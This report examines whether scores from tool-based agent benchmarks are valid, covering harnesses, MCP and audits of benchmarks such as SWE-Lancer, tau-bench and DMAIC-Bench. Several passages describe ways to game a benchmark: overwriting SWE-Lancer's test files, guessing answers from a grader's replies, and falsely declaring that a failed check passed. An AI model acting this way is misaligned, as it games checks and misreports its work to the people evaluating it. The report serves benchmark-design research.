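# Measurement validity when AI agents are tested through tools

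## What changes when a test becomes a tool session

Developers, buyers and governments compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In the simplest benchmarks for language models, every model gets the same prompt, and a program or a person marks its single reply. Many newer benchmarks instead give the model tools, so it can look things up, run commands or change files over many steps before handing in a result. This is closer to the work people now give AI systems, but it makes the score harder to interpret. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, call this difficulty an identification problem. When two models get different scores, one may be more capable, but the gap may also come from the software around each model, changes in the environment the tools act on, or marking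 conventions.

In this report, "model" means the trained language model alone, at a stated reasoning setting (many models have a control for how long they reason before answering). A model on its own only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a request, and other software, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result. The harness also builds the context (the text the model receives at each step), retries failed tool calls and controls when the session ends. Many papers call the harness a "scaffold". Usage is unsettled enough that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026).

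An agent is a model and its harness working together. The entrant is the model, agent or team that a leaderboard ranks. Each run, or attempt at a task, leaves a transcript, which records the agent's messages, tool calls and results. Other writers call this a trace or a log. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also includes the model's reasoning in the transcript. The grader is the program, language model or person that decides whether the run succeeded.

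### One task in two forms

In an invented task, a company runs buses from three depots, Ashby, Birch and Cole. The task is to find which depot had the highest share of late departures last week, and what that share was. A departure counts as late only if the bus left more than five minutes after the timetabled time, and cancelled departures are left out of the count. The table of departures has 230 rows, 15 of them cancellations. Among the rest, Ashby has 9 late departures out of 75 (12.0%), Birch 12 out of 80 (15.0%) and Cole 6 out of 60 (10.0%). The correct answer is Birch, 15.0%.

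In the single-answer form, the prompt contains the question, both rules and all 230 rows. The model replies, and the grader compares the reply with the stored answer. Test conditions can still differ slightly between models. Zhu and colleagues point out that a prompt which passes through one company's interface may hit a stricter content filter at another's. But every model gets the same information in the same form, so a wrong reply is fairly direct evidence that the model misread a rule or miscounted.

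In the tool form, the prompt contains only the question and a note that tools are available. One tool, `get_rules`, returns the two rules. Another, `get_departures`, takes the first day of a week and returns the table fifty rows at a time. The last, `submit_answer`, takes a depot and a percentage. The arithmetic is the same as before, but a careful agent needs seven calls: one for the rules, five for the pages of the table and one to submit.

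The first call should be `get_rules`, but nothing forces an agent to make it. An agent that skips the rules has to guess what "late" means. The natural guess is any delay, which gives Ashby as the answer, because many buses there left two or three minutes behind schedule. Whether the agent makes the call depends on both the model and the harness. One harness may include a standing instruction to read all rules before acting, and another may fetch the rules itself and paste them into the context before the model starts. Standing instructions vary a good deal. Zhu and colleagues compare one of about 200 words, which specifies only the output format, with one of about 2,000 words that adds worked examples, a planning procedure and a step for revising the plan.

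Suppose the agent writes a date with the day first, but the server requires the year first and returns an error that explains the format. If the harness shows the model this error, the model can correct the date with one extra call. If the harness doesn't pass on the error, the model has no information about what went wrong and may keep sending the same date until the run ends.

Once the date is corrected, the tool returns the first page, which has fifty rows and a marker showing that more follow. The rows are sorted by depot, so an agent that stops here has seen only Ashby departures and will answer Ashby. If the agent keeps reading pages, its context fills up. Some harnesses then drop the oldest messages, including the one that contains the rules. Others summarise earlier material, or store it and retrieve it on request. The harness may also supply its own tools, such as a Python interpreter,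 which lets the model count the late departures with a few lines of code instead of counting 215 rows by reading them.

All of this uses up calls, tokens (the units of text by which providers charge), money and time. Under a cap of ten calls, the careful agent has three left, while an agent that gets the date wrong four times runs out before it can submit. Without a cap, a well-funded entrant can run the whole task five times and submit the majority answer.

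The date of the run also matters if the table is live. Suppose the company corrects its records on Wednesday to show that four of the Birch buses marked late had left on time. Birch drops to 8 out of 80, or 10.0%, and Ashby now leads with 12.0%. An entrant that ran on Monday and one that ran on Thursday have taken different tests under the same name. If the grader still uses Monday's answer, it will mark the Thursday entrant's correct answer wrong.

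The last call, `submit_answer`, expects a number, but an agent may send "15%" as text. A strict server rejects it and a lenient one converts it. Zhu and colleagues note that harnesses also differ in how strictly they read a model's tool calls, so a stray comma in the request can count as a failed call under one and go through under another. Some agents write the right answer in a closing message and never call `submit_answer`. If the tool replies "incorrect" and accepts another try, an agent can work through the three depots and find the right answer from the grader's replies instead of from the data.

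The grader gives zero to the agent that skipped the rules, the agent that stopped after one page and the agent that ran out of calls, so evaluators can distinguish these failures only by reading the transcripts.

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Universe*, a benchmark that uses real online services, express the dependence on the harness as a function. They define a task τ by its goal, its starting context and the set of tools available. The result is E(m, a, τ), which equals 1 if model m, paired with agent design a (roughly the harness), completes the task and 0 if it does not. A leaderboard that lists only models either omits a or holds it constant. The bus task suggests that the function needs more arguments, since the date of the run and the budget can each change the result from 1 to 0 while m, a and the wording of the task stay the same.

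### What the Model Context Protocol settles

Benchmark authors can offer tools like these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to find and call tools and to read data. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024 to replace the separate connectors that developers had been writing for each combination of application and service.

The maintainers' overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), distinguishes a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools or data, on the same machine or across the internet. The host creates a client for each server to maintain the connection. In the bus task, the benchmark would run a server offering the three tools, and the entrant's harness would act as the host.

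A server can offer tools (functions the model can call), resources (data to read, such as a file or the layout of a database) and prompts (reusable templates for instructions). The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The host gives the model these descriptions. When the model writes a call, the host intercepts it, sends it to the right server as a `tools/call` request and adds the result to the conversation.

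Model Context Protocol (2026) also specifies who controls each of these. The user invokes prompts, the application manages resources and the model calls tools. A benchmark author has to account for this when deciding where to put the rules. If the rules sit behind a tool, the model receives them only if it calls that tool. If the same text is a resource, the host application normally decides whether to supply it, and a model whose host never attaches resources has to work without the rules.

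Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) divides errors into two classes. Protocol errors are faults in the request itself, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. Tool execution errors include problems such as a date in the wrong format. Clients *should* show execution errors to the model and *may* show it protocol errors, so a host that shows neither ignores a recommendation but breaks no absolute requirement. The Model Context Protocol proposal that moved faulty inputs into the execution class describes a case much like the bus error. When using a flight-booking tool, the coding application Cursor would typically send a date in the wrong year and then repeat the same request three times, because the explanation of the error never reached the model.

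Other parts of the bus task fall outside the standard. Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) covers long lists of tools, resources and prompts but not the data that a tool returns, so the fifty-row pages and their "more" marker would be the benchmark author's own design. Servers must limit the rate of calls, but the specification lets them choose the limit. Servers may also show different tools to callers with different credentials.

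The Model Context Protocol (2026) team released the current version, dated 28 July 2026, with one change that bears on testing. Earlier versions had sessions built into the protocol, and this one has none: each request stands alone. A server that needs to remember something between calls returns a handle, a short identifier, and the model has to pass it back each time. Suppose the bus benchmark allows ten calls per attempt. The server could issue an attempt number at the start and count calls against it. A harness that trims old messages might then lose the number along with the rules, and the agent would fail for a reason that has nothing to do with buses. (The "tool session" of this section's title is the informal kind, one agent's run from first call to last.)

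Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, so no single AI company now owns the standard. The foundation is a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The Model Context Protocol (2025) team reported at the time that the project would keep control of its technical direction. Under the project's governance rules, changes to the specification go through written proposals, core maintainers vote on them, and two lead maintainers can veto any decision. Maintainers serve as individuals, and companies have no seats. The protocol's blog gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version, with two releases a year after that. A benchmark that runs for several years will therefore span several versions, so each report needs to name the version it used.

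MCP standardizes how calls are sent. According to the overview, it does not dictate how applications use language models or manage the context they receive, and Zhu and colleagues describe it as covering "one slice of the harness". Two entrants can both follow the specification fully even if one has web search, a hundred times the other's token budget and the rules already in its standing instructions. Limits on the information and resources an agent may use have to come from the benchmark protocol. Unlike MCP, a benchmark protocol covers everything that turns a task into a score, including the environment, the information available, the permitted actions, the scoring and the checks.

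### Validity and reliability

A score is valid to the extent that it means what its publisher claims it means. It is reliable to the extent that the score, or a ranking built on it, would stay the same under other tasks, harnesses or runs of the same kind. The two can come apart. Suppose the author of the bus benchmark left "Birch, 15.0" as the sample input in the description of `submit_answer`. Every agent could copy it on every run. The scores would be perfectly stable, and they would show nothing about anyone's ability to work out a rate from a table. Repetition cannot reveal this kind of fault; someone has to look at what the agents did. (Formal conditions for validity exist, but the everyday sense is enough here.)

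Conversely, a well-made task can yield an unstable ranking, because the same model can write different things on different runs. Suppose one agent solves the bus task 60% of the time and another 50%. After a single run each, the better agent is ahead with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the worse one is ahead with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and they tie half the time. A one-run leaderboard would therefore put the two in the wrong order one time in five, even if the task tests exactly the right ability.

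One practical question for anyone reading a leaderboard is whether the comparison between entrants is fair, and the answer depends on the claim being made. Zhu and colleagues distinguish comparing models under a fixed harness from comparing complete products, where a better harness is a legitimate advantage. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach and runs every model through one minimal agent. A fixed harness removes a large source of difference, though it may suit one model better than another. A product comparison can let each entrant bring its own software, but its result applies to the whole agent and does not show which model is better.

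Tool sessions also raise the question of what information each entrant could reach, and whether the benchmark's author intended that access. Web search is a legitimate part of some tasks, but in others it can expose the answer key. An agent with access to a file system or a browser can reach much that no tool description mentions, so the list of tools is not enough to answer the question.

The remaining question is whether someone else could get the same score by testing the same entrant on another day or by having another grader mark the same runs. Live data makes this hard. Zhu and colleagues argue that without reproducible conditions, a score is "a joint property of the model and the moment" of the test. Freezing the bus table would make Monday's run comparable with Thursday's, but the test would then leave out the corrections companies make to their records, which a working agent has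 to cope with.

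## When a score supports a claim about ability

By 2024 researchers were having trouble reproducing the scores that developers published for their agents. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran some of the agents tested on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on cloned websites. Many of the published accuracy figures were higher than the best of five reruns. Some of the published baseline figures were lower than the worst of five, which would make a new agent's advantage look larger than it was.

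They gave five causes. Scoring scripts were often written for one design of agent, so developers with a different design wrote their own. Benchmarks made for models also suited agents poorly. Some agents try their code on example cases before submitting it, but three of the HumanEval problems have no example cases. The developers of two agents dropped those problems and the developers of another wrote new cases, yet the leaderboard site Papers with Code listed agents and plain models together. Cost was another cause. One run of SWE-bench, a benchmark of more than 2,000 real software issues, could cost over $8,000 at a cap of $4 per task, so few teams repeated their runs or reported error bars. Test environments also affected results. WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user can post, so posting tasks fail more often when an agent does them one after another. Finally, evaluations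 contained bugs that no standard procedure was in place to catch. The developers of the agents LATS and STeP both counted some failed tasks as successes and left some tasks out.

Fixing all five would make scores easier to reproduce but wouldn't settle what they mean. STeP led the WebArena leaderboard at the time with 35.8%, more than double the best baseline in the WebArena paper. Its developers had written procedures for the benchmark's tasks into the harness. For instance, the agent finds a user's profile on the Reddit copy by adding a fixed ending to the current web address, a method that fails if the site changes its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues didn't object to the design, since STeP's developers wanted to combine procedures for tasks they knew in advance. But a company choosing a web agent might expect a similar success rate on other websites, which the score doesn't support.

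Kapoor and colleagues proposed matching the test to the breadth of the claim. If a developer claims only that an agent can do one kind of school maths problem, hidden problems of the same kind are enough. A claim about booking flights needs hidden cases in which conditions have changed, and a claim about using the web in general needs hidden tasks. Of the 17 agent benchmarks they classified, five had a suitable hidden set or a stated plan for one. In many cases they had to guess how broad a claim the benchmark's developers intended.

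### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

A year later, Zhu, Jin and colleagues turned criticisms like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). The checklist rests on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the benchmark's grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. Together, these conditions link ability to task success and task success to a positive result, and each link has to hold in both directions.

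On the bus task, task validity would fail if a rate limit stopped an able agent from reading all five pages, or if a tool description revealed the answer, "Birch, 15.0". Outcome validity would fail if the grader marked Thursday's correct answer against Monday's key. Both conditions assume that an agent either has an ability or lacks it, which does not describe an agent that solves the bus task 60% of the time. In practice, the conditions are an ideal, and evaluators can measure how far a benchmark falls short of it.

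The checklist has 43 items. Ten concern the task, such as clearing leftover data between runs, keeping answers out of the agent's reach and supplying a program that solves every task, to show that the tasks are solvable. Twenty concern the grader, and which of them apply depends on how it works. If it searches the reply for a string, for example, an agent must not be able to pass by listing every possible answer. The other thirteen concern reporting, including confidence intervals, human scores and the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

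To choose benchmarks for the audit, the team collected 78 that eight large AI developers had used in announcements and reports between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won academic awards. They counted 25 as agentic, meaning their tasks require multi-step reasoning or running commands. They studied 17 of these and assessed ten popular open-source ones that covered the main abilities and grading methods. Each item earned one point or none, and when an item revealed a fault, the team ran experiments to measure the fault's effect.

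Seven of the ten benchmarks failed task validity, seven failed outcome validity and all ten had gaps in their reporting. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files inside without the password and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. In OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, which lowered a leading agent's score by 28 percentage points.

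The item-by-item results reproduce the counts of seven if missing a single item is enough for a benchmark to fail. By that rule, MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, fails task validity only because its prompt leaves out the versions of tools such as Python, a far less serious fault than SWE-Lancer's. The team also chose popular benchmarks rather than a random sample and assessed them as they stood in 2025, so the counts are weak evidence about agent benchmarks in general or later versions of these ten.

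τ-bench passes every task-validity item in those results, even though it supplies the paper's main example of a task-validity failure. In τ-bench an agent acts as a customer-service representative for an airline or a shop. It talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database, and changes the database when company policy allows. Some requests are impossible on purpose. A customer may want a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should check the ticket and refuse. The grader compares the final database with the expected one and, on some tasks, looks for required words in the agent's replies. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, but so does doing nothing at all.

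Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing and returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. In the conference slides *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu compares the airline figure with 35% for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model of the time. Repeating the test does not expose the problem. If a task counts as solved only when the agent succeeds on every one of several attempts, an ordinary agent's score tends to fall as the number of attempts grows, but the do-nothing agent's airline score stays at 38%.

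Whether this is a failure of task validity or outcome validity depends on what counts as doing the task. If the task is to leave the database as policy requires, the idle agent did it with no knowledge of the policy, so task validity fails. If the task is to check the ticket and refuse the customer's request, the idle agent didn't do it but the grader marked it as a success, so outcome validity fails. The paper's main text treats the problem as a failure of task validity, while its item-by-item results treat it as a failure of outcome validity. Under either view, anyone who knew that the idle agent scored 38% would have hesitated to interpret a score of 35% as a third of the job done. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA reported a trivial baseline, which was a search engine.

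### Protocol validity

The two conditions leave it unclear how much of an agent's surroundings belongs to "the task". Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability*, include all of them. They write a benchmark protocol as

P = {E, I, S, V}

in which E stands for the environment, I for the flow of information, S for scoring and V for verification. For the bus task, E would be the server and its table of departures. I would cover everything the agent can observe, from the rules to the error messages. S compares the answer with the key and gives credit. V is the evidence that the agent earned the credit in a way that fits the claim, for example a transcript in which it fetched all five pages before answering.

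On this account, a protocol is valid if the intended ability remains necessary for earning the score. As worded, this definition misses faults that only lower scores, though Shao and colleagues treat these as protocol faults elsewhere in the paper. OSWorld's broken Chrome tasks, for example, denied credit to able agents without giving any to agents that lacked the ability. The definition is also very strict, because even a small chance of guessing Birch and 15.0% means the ability isn't strictly necessary. A more practical test is how much credit agents can get without the ability.

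To answer it, Shao and colleagues separate what a protocol exposes, what an agent exploits and whether the score misleads. An exposure is information or control that affects the score and that the agent was meant to do without. The agent exploits it by using it to obtain or improve the score. The score misleads if it then overstates the intended ability, and they measure the overstatement as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

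which is the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it.

Exposed answers, exploitation and misleading scores can occur separately. In one task from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, the expected results of a database operation were in a folder the agent could read. The agent never used them and wrote a real implementation, so its score was sound. In a task from WildClawBench, another benchmark, an agent read a book chapter, stopped without writing the required summary, and received full marks. Its score was misleading even though the agent had exploited nothing.

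Much of this overlaps with the checklist, which already has items on keeping answers away from agents. What Shao and colleagues add is that an agent can follow every rule and still spoil the measurement, because ordinary actions such as searching the web or storing a result for reuse may replace the ability under test. They also argue that validity can expire. The AutoLab agent ignored the folder, but a later agent might open it, so a protocol needs a new check when the agents, tasks or graders change. (Their audit of transcripts applies the same distinctions.)

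### Whether validity losses multiply

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, tries to put a number on the validity of a whole evaluation. He divides it into three layers and proposes the bound

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ measures how closely a benchmark's mix of tasks matches the mix that would represent the ability perfectly. It equals one minus the total variation distance between the two mixes. If a benchmark has 70% look-ups and 30% calculations, and the ideal mix is 40% look-ups and 60% calculations, the distance is 0.3 and V₁ is 0.7. V₂ measures how closely an agent's results with simulated users, such as τ-bench's customers, match its results with real people. V₃ measures how well graders agree with an independent reference, after correcting for chance agreement.

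In Caban's example, an evaluation loses 30% of its "valid signal" in the tasks, 20% in the simulation and 25% in the grading, which leaves at most 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75).

Caban could not complete this calculation for any of the benchmarks he examined. He had the best evidence for V₂, because other researchers had run τ-bench's retail tasks with both real people and simulated customers. From the calibration errors in their results, he derives a V₂ of 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. He sets V₂ to 1 for OSWorld, SWE-bench and WebArena, which have no simulated users.

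V₃ has no value for τ-bench, OSWorld, SWE-bench or WebArena. The first three grade with fixed rules, so there is no second grader to disagree. WebArena uses a language model to grade some of its tasks, but nobody has published how well that grader agrees with people. A fixed rule can also be perfectly consistent but wrong. In Caban's example, a rule that looks for the word "Paris" in an answer about the capital of France accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". His third layer therefore measures reliability when the question is validity. He acknowledges that the model doesn't yet cover fixed rules that test the wrong thing, which the checklist covers under outcome validity.

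The V₁ figures come from the checklist audit, and they do not measure what the definition describes.

| Benchmark | V₁ | What the underlying figure measured |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | 0.62 | Airline tasks that a do-nothing agent passes (38%) |
| OSWorld | 0.72 | Points that one agent lost in the Chrome section because websites had changed (28) |
| SWE-bench | 0.59 | Share of the leaderboard that changed when researchers added tests (41%) |
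| WebArena | 0.97 | Error from lenient string matching and an unchecked model grader (1.4–5.2%) |

The τ-bench row combines an airline figure for the tasks with a retail figure for the simulated customers. Using the retail figure for the tasks too, which is 6%, would raise V₁ to 0.94 and the product of the first two layers for Standard American English speakers from 0.55 to 0.83.

The SWE-bench figure is also doubtful. Caban uses the number for SWE-bench Verified, a version that human developers vetted. An appendix to the checklist paper gives 41% for Verified and 24% for the Lite version, but the team's blog post, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, swaps the two figures. The paper's introduction and the conference slides also give 24% for Verified. With that figure, V₁ would be 0.76.

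Even corrected numbers would not fit the definition, because none of them is a distance between two mixes of tasks. Airline customers sometimes ask for refunds they aren't due, so a benchmark full of such requests could closely match an airline's real work, with V₁ near 1. An agent that does nothing would still pass many of its tasks.

The multiplication is not well justified either. Caban presents it as a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem, and it assumes that the losses in the three layers are independent. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 30 have a faulty set-up, 20 have an unrealistic customer and 25 get the wrong grade. If the faults are independent, about 42 tasks have none. If no task has more than one fault, only 25 have none. If the faults overlap as much as possible, 70 have none, so on this reading the product isn't an upper limit.

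Faults in real benchmarks overlap. The impossible requests in τ-bench can count against the task or against the grader, and a formula that penalized both would count one fault twice. The three quantities are also of different kinds (a distance, a correlation and an agreement coefficient that can fall below zero), so it is unclear what their product measures. Caban proposes that nobody should base important decisions on a benchmark with a bound of 0.50 or lower without independent validation, but there is currently no sound figure to compare with that threshold.

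His more modest point, that one good layer cannot make up for a bad one, seems right. If the simulated customers don't behave like real ones, even perfect agreement between graders is only agreement about unrealistic conversations.

### One published solution, two claims

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparators, each of which compares two values and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. In one AutoLab task, the agent has to search for a network that sorts 16 inputs with as few comparators as possible. The task's metadata mentions a known 60-comparator network whose construction is public. In a run that Shao and colleagues examined, the agent submitted this published network and the grader gave it full marks, although the transcript contained no independent search.

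Suppose the rules allow web search and an agent looks up a correct sorting network with 60 comparators. The score supports the claim that the agent can obtain such a network, and an engineer who needs one has little reason to care where it came from. But the score is not evidence for or against the claim that the agent can derive a small sorting network itself, since it may have been able to but had no need to.

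The checklist's conditions work well for this case, provided that someone specifies the ability being tested. Outcome validity holds if the task is to submit a correct network, because the grader confirmed one. Task validity holds for the ability to obtain a network but not for the ability to derive one. The same is true of protocol validity, because an agent that can look the network up still has to be able to find it but no longer has to be able to derive it. Caban's formula misses this difference because none of its three terms depends on whether the agent could look up the answer. V₁ can be close to 1 because the task may be quite typical of algorithm design, V₂ is 1 because there is no simulated user, and V₃ is undefined because a fixed rule does the grading.

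The same score, from the same task, tools, transcript and grade, can support one claim but not another. Validity is therefore a property of the claim someone makes from a score. Calling a benchmark valid is shorthand for saying that its scores support its publisher's claim.

The interpretation of a score can depend heavily on the claim it is used to support. On Frontier Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Shao and colleagues found that runs whose answers closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, while the remaining runs averaged 0.403. They report the difference, 0.447, as the effect of removing access to the answer, and describe the comparison as being on the same tasks. But the runs that found the paper may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how persistently the agent searched. Running the same agent with the paper blocked would give a better estimate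 of the effect.

A claim about ability must be worth making as well as supported by the score. Otherwise, a publisher could defend any benchmark by narrowing the claim until the score supported it. A score of 100% on SWE-Lancer might show only that an agent can overwrite some test files, which is of no use to someone hiring it to write software. By contrast, users often do want an agent that can obtain a known answer.

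To support a claim that an agent can derive a solution, a publisher can use a problem whose solution nobody has published, as Shao and colleagues recommend. Switching off web search is easier but less effective, because the model may reproduce a published solution from its training data. Switching off search also makes the test less informative for buyers whose agents will have it.

It must also be clear whether the claim is about a model or an agent. A model cannot search the web by itself, so "can obtain the network" is a claim about an agent with a search tool. A claim about deriving the network may also be about the agent, since the harness could contain a program that tries millions of networks while the model does little more than start it. Similarly, STeP's score on WebArena reflected procedures that people had written into the harness.

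Kapoor and colleagues describe a benchmark, NovelQA, that is reasonable for comparing how models handle long texts but misleading about what a question-answering product would cost to run. NovelQA asks all the questions about a novel at once. Users of a product would usually ask one at a time, and a system that rereads the whole novel for each question would add that cost every time. Under NovelQA's procedure, a system that retrieves only the relevant passages costs half as much as one that reads everything. When questions come one at a time, it costs less than a twentieth as much, at roughly equal accuracy.

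All ten benchmarks in the audit passed the checklist item on stating what the benchmark evaluates. For four of them, including τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified, the stated target was both models and agents. A benchmark can evaluate both if evaluators run several models in several harnesses, but a single score comes from one model in one harness and supports a claim only about that pair.

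## How published benchmarks deliver rules, data and submissions

Whether a score supports a claim depends partly on what the agent knew about the task, what it could access and what budget it had. Benchmark designers make these choices and describe them in the specification, usually a paper with long appendices. Four recent benchmarks that supply a controlled environment differ widely in these choices.

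USACOArena is a programming contest for agents, described in *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Its problems come from the USA Computing Olympiad, a contest for school students, and each agent gets a budget of credits. A match has 12 problems worth between 1 and 10 points each, and a program scores only if it passes every test.

*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can answer questions about a fictional company using its business software. The benchmark generates the company's staff, customers and support tickets from a random seed and loads them into simulated versions of products such as Salesforce, which holds sales records. A program then works out the correct answers from the same generated data.

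DMAIC-Bench covers industrial quality control, where an early check can show that a later analysis would be worthless. If inspectors can't agree on which circuit boards are faulty, for instance, there is no point in studying the fault rate in their records. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, built 97 tasks to see whether agents stop or change course when a check fails. (The letters stand for define, measure, analyse, improve and control, the stages of a standard method for improving quality.)

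AstaBench, from the Allen Institute for AI, combines 11 benchmarks of scientific work, from finding papers to running experiments. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) argues that without a shared search tool, nobody can tell whether a winning agent is more capable or just has a better source of information.

### Rules and tool discovery

In USACOArena, the rules are in the prompt. On every turn, an MCP server sends the agent its score, the credits it has used, the list of problems and the current ranking. The agent replies with one of five actions: view a problem, buy a hint, test code, submit a solution or leave the contest. All agents get the same kinds of information and the same actions. However, the ranking shows rivals' scores, so an agent's decisions could depend on who else is competing.

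The prompt that Zhou and colleagues describe as free of strategic guidance includes the advice that solving problems is "much more important than minimizing the consumed credit". That is a fairly strong hint in a test of how agents manage a budget.

The DMAIC-Bench instruction describes the business problem, the output format and how to ask for data. It also lists 50 statistical methods, but the list is the same for every task, so it doesn't indicate which ones to use. The instruction omits the thresholds that the early checks have to meet. An agent may learn some of them by asking for data too soon, because the refusal states the missing check and its threshold.

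The standard instruction also omits the scoring rule that stopping early can count as a complete answer. When Peng and colleagues added this rule, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% at the points where an agent should stop or change course, but fell from 82% to 67% at the points where it should continue. Most models improved much less at deciding when to stop or change course, and 12 of the 13 stayed below 50% on those decisions. The missing rule therefore can't explain the poor results in general, but GPT-6 Astra's original 23% reflects how it interprets an instruction that doesn't mention stopping as much as whether it can recognise a failed check.

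Era by Eon gives agents less information about their tools than the other benchmarks do. The prompt lists none of the roughly 290 available tools. The agent starts with three general tools for listing the company's systems, describing a chosen system's tools and calling a chosen tool. Gruenbaum and colleagues treat this search as part of what they are measuring. That is reasonable if the claim is about working in an unfamiliar company, but any wrong answer could then be due to the agent not finding the right tool. The questions are more explicit than the one in the bus task, and those that span several systems include definitions and a rule for breaking ties.

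Other benchmarks give the model the tool descriptions from the start, so the length of the list matters. Supplying only the relevant tools removes part of the agent's task, which is to select them. For their main results on MCP-Universe, Luo and colleagues connected only the servers relevant to each task. When they connected seven servers with 94 tools for every task, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on map and route tasks fell from 22% to 11% (from ten to five of 45 tasks), and GPT-4.1's rate on browser tasks fell from 23% to 15% (from nine to six of 39). With so few tasks, the size of the effect is uncertain.

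### What the agent can reach

Every run in Era by Eon gets its own copy of the company's data, which the harness deletes afterwards, so runs can't interfere with one another. The tools are read-only, so an agent can't alter a record that a later question depends on, but the benchmark also can't test whether an agent would damage a real company's records.

Gruenbaum and colleagues take two further precautions that would have helped several of the benchmarks in the checklist audit. Before a run, the harness reads the simulated products to confirm that they hold the right records. If they don't, it reports the affected questions as not asked instead of wrong. A separate audit checks that an agent could get the facts it needs through the tools. This audit found a question that no agent could have answered, because it required matching recorded phone calls to customers by an internal number that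 the call-recording product never shows.

DMAIC-Bench releases its data in batches. The agent asks for a batch in plain language, and a program called the data steward either writes it to the agent's disk or refuses. Some batches stay locked until the agent has requested an earlier one or declared the result of a check. The steward deliberately doesn't verify the declaration, because the benchmark is meant to test whether agents restrain themselves. An agent can therefore report that a failed check passed and still get the data. Of the 49 tasks in which the agent should stop or change course, 40 have no such lock on the step it should avoid.

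The answers are in a separate container (an isolated environment with its own files) that the agent's container cannot reach. The agent's container also has no network connection. This setup is a much stronger barrier than SWE-Lancer's writable archive.

This kind of isolation is harder for scientific work, which involves looking things up. AstaBench provides search tools through MCP that return only papers from before a cut-off date. The cut-off is 17 October 2024 for one set of biology questions and 1 June 2025 for a test of finding papers. This prevents later papers from changing the right answer or revealing it, but a recent model may have been trained on the hidden papers. The filter also keeps the available information constant only if the underlying index doesn't change, since a 2023 paper added next year would still pass the filter.

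Developers can enter AstaBench agents that use tools other than the ones supplied, and Bragg and colleagues label each agent by the tools it uses. "Standard" agents use only the supplied tools. "Custom interface" agents use their own tools but are limited to the same dated papers or an equivalent environment for running code. All other agents are "fully custom", including commercial products such as OpenAI Deep Research.

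The labels show that two agents had different tools, but they can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the model. In the overall results, the institute's own Asta v0 scored 53.0% with fully custom tools. The next best was GPT-5 in ReAct, a simple harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, which scored 44.0% with standard tools. The nine-point gap therefore compares two whole products. Asta v0 also cost about 11 times as much per problem ($3.40 against $0.31). Most of its lead came from tasks that cover a whole research project, where it scored 68.8% against 36.1%. On coding tasks it scored lower, at 47.6% against 55.0%.

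### Live services and large toolsets

MCP-Universe gives agents 231 tasks and connects them to 11 servers with 133 tools in total. Most of the servers are for real services such as Google Maps, GitHub and Yahoo Finance. Luo and colleagues discarded tasks that models could easily do without the servers, so the remaining tasks are more likely to require the tools, at least for models from mid-2025.

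Of the benchmark's 84 grading programs, 48 fetch the current answer when they run, so a correct answer isn't marked wrong because the answer key is out of date. A flight price can still change in the minutes between the agent's search and the grader's. Correct grading also doesn't make scores from different months comparable, since a task may be harder in one month than in another.

LiveMCPBench and MCP-Bench, both from 2025, apply the live approach to larger toolsets. LiveMCPBench has 527 tools on 70 servers. MCP-Bench has 250 tools on 28 servers, and its task descriptions don't name the tools to use. LiveMCPBench uses a language model as its grader, and its scores vary when evaluators repeat the test. Luo and colleagues object that a model judge can't check today's prices because its knowledge ends with its training. A judge that reads the transcript could compare the agent's answer with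 what the tools returned, but this comparison would still assume that the agent called the right tool.

Live benchmarks give up a fixed set of information, but they contain difficulties that nobody had to invent. For example, the Yahoo Finance server returns an error if a request for a share price has the same start and end date, and models often made that request. A simulator has such a quirk only if its developers think of it or copy it from the real product. Agents with live web access might also find the benchmark's answers, and transcripts are the best evidence of this.

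### How answers come back

In Era by Eon, the agent gives one answer per question, and a program compares it with the stored answer and gives no partial credit. The right answer may be a number, a set, an ordered list or a statement that the company's systems don't contain the information.

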